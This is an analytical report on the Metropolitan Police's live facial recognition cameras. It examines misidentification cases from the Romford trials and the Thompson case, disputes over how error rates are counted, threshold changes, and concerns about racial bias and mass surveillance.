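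According to the Met's own notice, a small number of trained officers may use the app to help identify a person "for a law enforcement purpose", or to assess whether someone in detention is a risk to themselves or others. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), which summarises a report in The Independent, reports that 100 officers can photograph suspects without their consent and compare the photos with a million custody images. That is more than 400 times the size of the watchlist that the handheld devices searched at Romford. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the scans intrusive.

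According to Computer Weekly, Khan argues for the pilot on the grounds that officers can check someone's identity on the spot instead of arresting them and taking them to a police station. A photograph is plainly lighter treatment for someone police would otherwise have arrested, and people at Romford who refused a fingerprint scan after an alert did risk arrest. But someone who has crossed the road to avoid a fixed camera loses that option if an officer can photograph them with a phone. How often that happens will depend on whom officers treat as suspects, and particularly on whether they still consider avoiding the cameras suspicious.

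## Whether the cameras were accurate: stops seen on the street and rates counted by police

Carlo also argues that LFR is inaccurate, and she has publicised stops of people it misidentified. At 4.31pm on 14 February 2019, during the last of the Met's trials, the cameras in Romford matched a 14-year-old boy in school uniform with someone on the watchlist. The match scored 0.56, barely over the threshold. Officers in the street received the alert on their handheld devices and acted before the control room had assessed it. Five of them, in plain clothes, surrounded the boy, led him by the wrists into a side street and checked his identity. He was the wrong person, and the control room rejected the match too late to prevent the stop. Fussey and Murray describe him as visibly distressed.

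Carlo did not claim to have seen the stop. She told the researchers she had watched footage and spoken to the boy's mother, who was furious. But one of the researchers saw the stop at close quarters and later reviewed video of it, so in this case the Essex report independently confirms the campaigners' story. The accounts differ slightly, as Carlo spoke of four men and a search, while the researchers count five officers and mention only an identity check.

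Carlo also witnessed the other well-known case. On 23 February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, later her fellow claimant, after the cameras matched him with his brother. According to the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), a court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaking bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The judges list Carlo's account of witnessing the misidentification among the factual parts of her evidence, and the Met did not dispute that it happened.

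Officers threatened Thompson with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's press summary. They let him go after checking police records on his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. A 2024 BBC report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says they held him for 20 minutes; the South East Londoner says 30. A match between brothers is an unusual kind of mistake because the faces were alike, and better software might well repeat it.

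These cases prove that the system sometimes picks out the wrong person and that officers sometimes act on the mistake with force or threats. They also show how a mistake affects the person stopped, which an error rate does not. But nobody can work out how common mistakes are from these cases without a count of all the alerts, or of everyone who walked past.

### Counting the trial alerts

Fussey and Murray counted 46 alerts in the six trials they watched in 2018 and 2019. They set aside three that came before officers were in position and one repeat, which left 42. Officers rejected 16 of these and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. They checked the identities of the remaining 22 and found that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 wrongly.

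Of the 22 people police checked, 14 (64 per cent) were not the person on the watchlist. Police confirmed 8 of the 42 alerts (19 per cent) as correct. ITPro's *Met Police facial recognition plans "a breathtaking assault" on rights* quoted Carlo as saying in January 2020 that the Essex review had found LFR "81% inaccurate". That figure counts as errors the 14 wrong stops, the 16 alerts that officers rejected and the four people they lost. In a footnote, Fussey and Murray had warned against counting all unverified alerts as errors, because some may have been correct.

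The error rate was between 33 per cent, if all 20 unchecked alerts were right, and 81 per cent, if all were wrong. The true rate was probably near the top of that range. In two of the rejected alerts, the system had matched people of different sexes, and in another, people of different ethnicities.

Officers were not always right to reject a match, though. Half an hour before the schoolboy's alert, there was another with the same score of 0.56. As with the schoolboy, the control room rejected the match and officers in the street stopped the person anyway, but this person was someone they wanted. In Soho, officers in the van were starting to think a match was wrong because of an age difference when a colleague who had already gone after the person found that it was right. "About four in five" is a reasonable guess at the error rate in these trials, but Carlo presented it as a measurement.

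The results for Romford on 31 January 2019 were better, though there were only ten alerts. Eight were eligible. Of these, officers rejected two, lost one person and checked five people, three of whom were correctly matched. So 40 per cent of the people they checked had been misidentified, and police confirmed 38 per cent of the eligible alerts as correct. One of the three correct matches was the 15-year-old who was no longer wanted.

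Big Brother Watch's table of the Met's deployments up to May 2023 lists three true matches and seven false ones for the same day. The group appears to have subtracted three from all ten alerts. If so, the seven false matches include a correct one, because the person who was no longer wanted walked past again about an hour later and the cameras recognised them a second time.

Researchers who evaluated South Wales Police's trials called an alert false only if officers rejected it. That definition would put the Met's error rate too low, at 38 per cent (16 of 42), because it would count the 14 people whom officers stopped by mistake, including the schoolboy, as successes.

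The human check also gave little protection in those 14 stops. At Stratford, officers accepted every alert they dealt with, and all five people they checked had been misidentified. One officer had told colleagues at a briefing there that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers first overruled it midway through the third trial that the researchers watched.

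### Errors per face

In July 2019 Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner at the Met, called the Essex report's tone "negative and unbalanced". The Met preferred to compare errors with the total number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1 per cent for the same six trials, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. When the Met announced operational use in January 2020, its senior technologist, Johanna Morley, again said that the system raised a false alert for only one face in 1,000.

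The technology news site DIGIT reported that police also said then that the cameras could identify 70 per cent of suspects. Police cannot measure how often the cameras catch real suspects who walk past, because they don't know who got by unnoticed. The figure presumably comes from tests with the "blue list", a separate set of images of police officers and technical staff that the Met used to monitor the system.

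Carlo and the Met could both be right about the arithmetic. Big Brother Watch gives the example of Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one correct one. Dividing the false alerts by the faces scanned, as the police do, gives an error rate of 0.08 per cent, but 87.5 per cent of the alerts were wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second figure, while someone about to walk past the cameras would want the first.

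Big Brother Watch points out that the rate per face can look excellent even if the system never finds anyone. A British Transport Police trial in London came close to this. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the force spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

The share of alerts that are false also has a weakness, because it depends on how many wanted people happen to walk past. The second Stratford trial produced one alert in ten hours, and it was wrong, so the error rate was 100 per cent. Big Brother Watch has used such figures, saying in December 2018 that the share of false matches had risen from 98 to 100 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police conducting final live facial recognition trials before full evaluation*. The group's own table lists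 102 false matches out of 104, or 98 per cent, for the Met's first three trials. The 100 per cent figure was probably based on the six alerts at Stratford.

Carlo still chose the better measure for judging whether police should stop people because of an alert. National rules instead require fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, according to Essex Police (2026), a force that uses different software from the Met's. The Met's trials were close to that limit, yet most of the people officers checked had been misidentified.

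### What improved after the trials

The Met's results have since improved greatly by either measure. The figures for 2024 come from the High Court judgment, and those for 2024–25 from the Met's annual report.

| Period | False alerts per face scanned | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Six observed trials, 2018–19 | About 1 in 1,000 | Between 33% and 81% |
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | About 1 in 1,200 | 87.5% |
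| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | About 1 in 315,000 | 0.48% |

The annual report counts 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts and ten false alerts, which the Met gives as 0.0003 per cent of faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them, according to Jacques (2025) in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. Police therefore wrongly stopped six people that year, compared with 14 in the six trials. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 people in the Croydon pilot that followed.

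In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police website still listed the 2025 report as the latest, and no newer one appears to have been published by early December. After the High Court ruling, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported 12 false alerts for "last year". The judges had the same number for 1 January to 10 October 2025. That number fits the annual report, which covers slightly different dates.

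All these numbers come from the police and depend on officers finding out that an alert was false. Big Brother Watch says its observers have seen officers not stop people who had set off alerts, and that the Met sometimes recorded these matches as true. Only someone on the pavement could easily notice this. If the Met still does it, the true error rate is higher than 0.48 per cent.

However, it would have to happen on a huge scale to bring back the error rates of 2019. The group's own table shows the improvement, with 16 of the 19 matches in 2022 and 2023 listed as true. The group's headline figure in May 2023 was that 85 per cent of the Met's matches had been false, but 95 of those 150 false matches came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the Met was using an older algorithm.

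Part of the improvement comes from the higher threshold. The Met used 0.55 in the trials and 0.6 from January 2020, raised it to 0.62 for two weeks in July 2024, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. The judges understood that it had "always been 0.6 or more", which leaves out the trials. Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert in Soho and Romford, so it is possible to work out which of the 37 eligible alerts there would have met the later thresholds.

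| Threshold | Alerts | Checked and correct | Checked and wrong | Rejected or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, as used | 37 | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.60 would have prevented eight of the nine wrong stops, including the schoolboy's, but would also have lost two correct matches. At 0.64 there would have been no wrong stops, but the system would have missed five of the eight people it correctly recognised. Scores from the old software do not carry over exactly to the new, so these figures are only an illustration. They show why a very low rate of false alerts is an incomplete measure of accuracy, since a police force can nearly always reduce false alerts by letting more wanted people walk past.

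The threshold cannot explain all of the improvement, because it was 0.6 both at Oxford Circus in February 2020 and in the first half of 2024, when false alerts were much rarer. Better software and pictures probably account for a good part of the difference, although one bad day at Oxford Circus is a weak baseline. The Met's supplier is still the Japanese company NEC. The force had already changed to a more accurate NEC algorithm in 2017 and installed better cameras before the Romford trials.

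The Met now also has laboratory results, which it lacked in 2019. In a study with Home Office funding, the National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, tested how accurate the algorithm was and whether it worked equally well for different groups. At a threshold of 0.6, the system correctly matched 89 per cent of the people it should have recognised, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. It wrongly flagged one person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, but only one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, because each extra image is another chance for a passer-by to resemble someone on the list.

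The Met's watchlists have grown since the trials, from about 2,400 images at Romford to an average of 15,537 between September 2024 and May 2025. Even so, the force's recorded results on the street have been better than the laboratory test predicted. The test may have been harder than ordinary use, or police may not learn of every false alert.

### Race, scale and principle

Eight of the ten false alerts in the 2025 report involved Black people. The Met said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

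Research by Zoë Garbett, published by the London Assembly, found that more than half of LFR deployments in 2024 were in areas with higher-than-average Black populations. The highest share it mentions is 40 per cent, in Thornton Heath. If 40 per cent of everyone scanned had been Black, and each false alert were equally likely to fall on anyone, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 80 times. About half the people scanned would have to be Black for the result not to be unusual by the normal statistical test. The Met may have made a different comparison, and nobody knows the ethnicity of everyone who walked past.

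Even a real imbalance would not prove that the software is worse at recognising Black faces. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it. Jake Hurfurt, who leads investigations at Big Brother Watch, has pointed to bias in how police use the technology and their watchlists. That criticism would apply even if the algorithm were equally accurate for every face.

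The laboratory test found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a setting of 0.6, but all seven people wrongly flagged at that setting were from ethnic minorities, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. Fussey told the Guardian, whose report Briefly summarises, that the study did not support the Met's claims that the system was free of bias. Seven errors are too few to establish bias or rule it out. In the High Court, nobody challenged the Met's description of the study, and Carlo and Thompson did not bring a claim under equality law.

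Big Brother Watch now relies less on error rates. In its response to the annual report, the group objected to the scale of the scanning, called LFR "a mass surveillance tool" and said that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest (Big Brother Watch, 2025). The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 962 arrests for the period, fewer than half the number of alerts. The gap does not measure mistaken identity, because watchlists can also include missing people and offenders under court orders, whom police may want to check but not arrest.

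Carlo had made some of these arguments before. In 2019 she told Fussey and Murray that LFR gave stop and search a "veil" of objectivity, and in 2020 she was calling it an assault on rights. Accuracy does not answer the objection to mass surveillance and may strengthen it, since a system that recognises people reliably is also better at tracking them. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that when the Met announced cameras for the West End and Soho in June 2026, Big Brother Watch urged it to stop until Parliament had legislated, and raised racial bias among its concerns.
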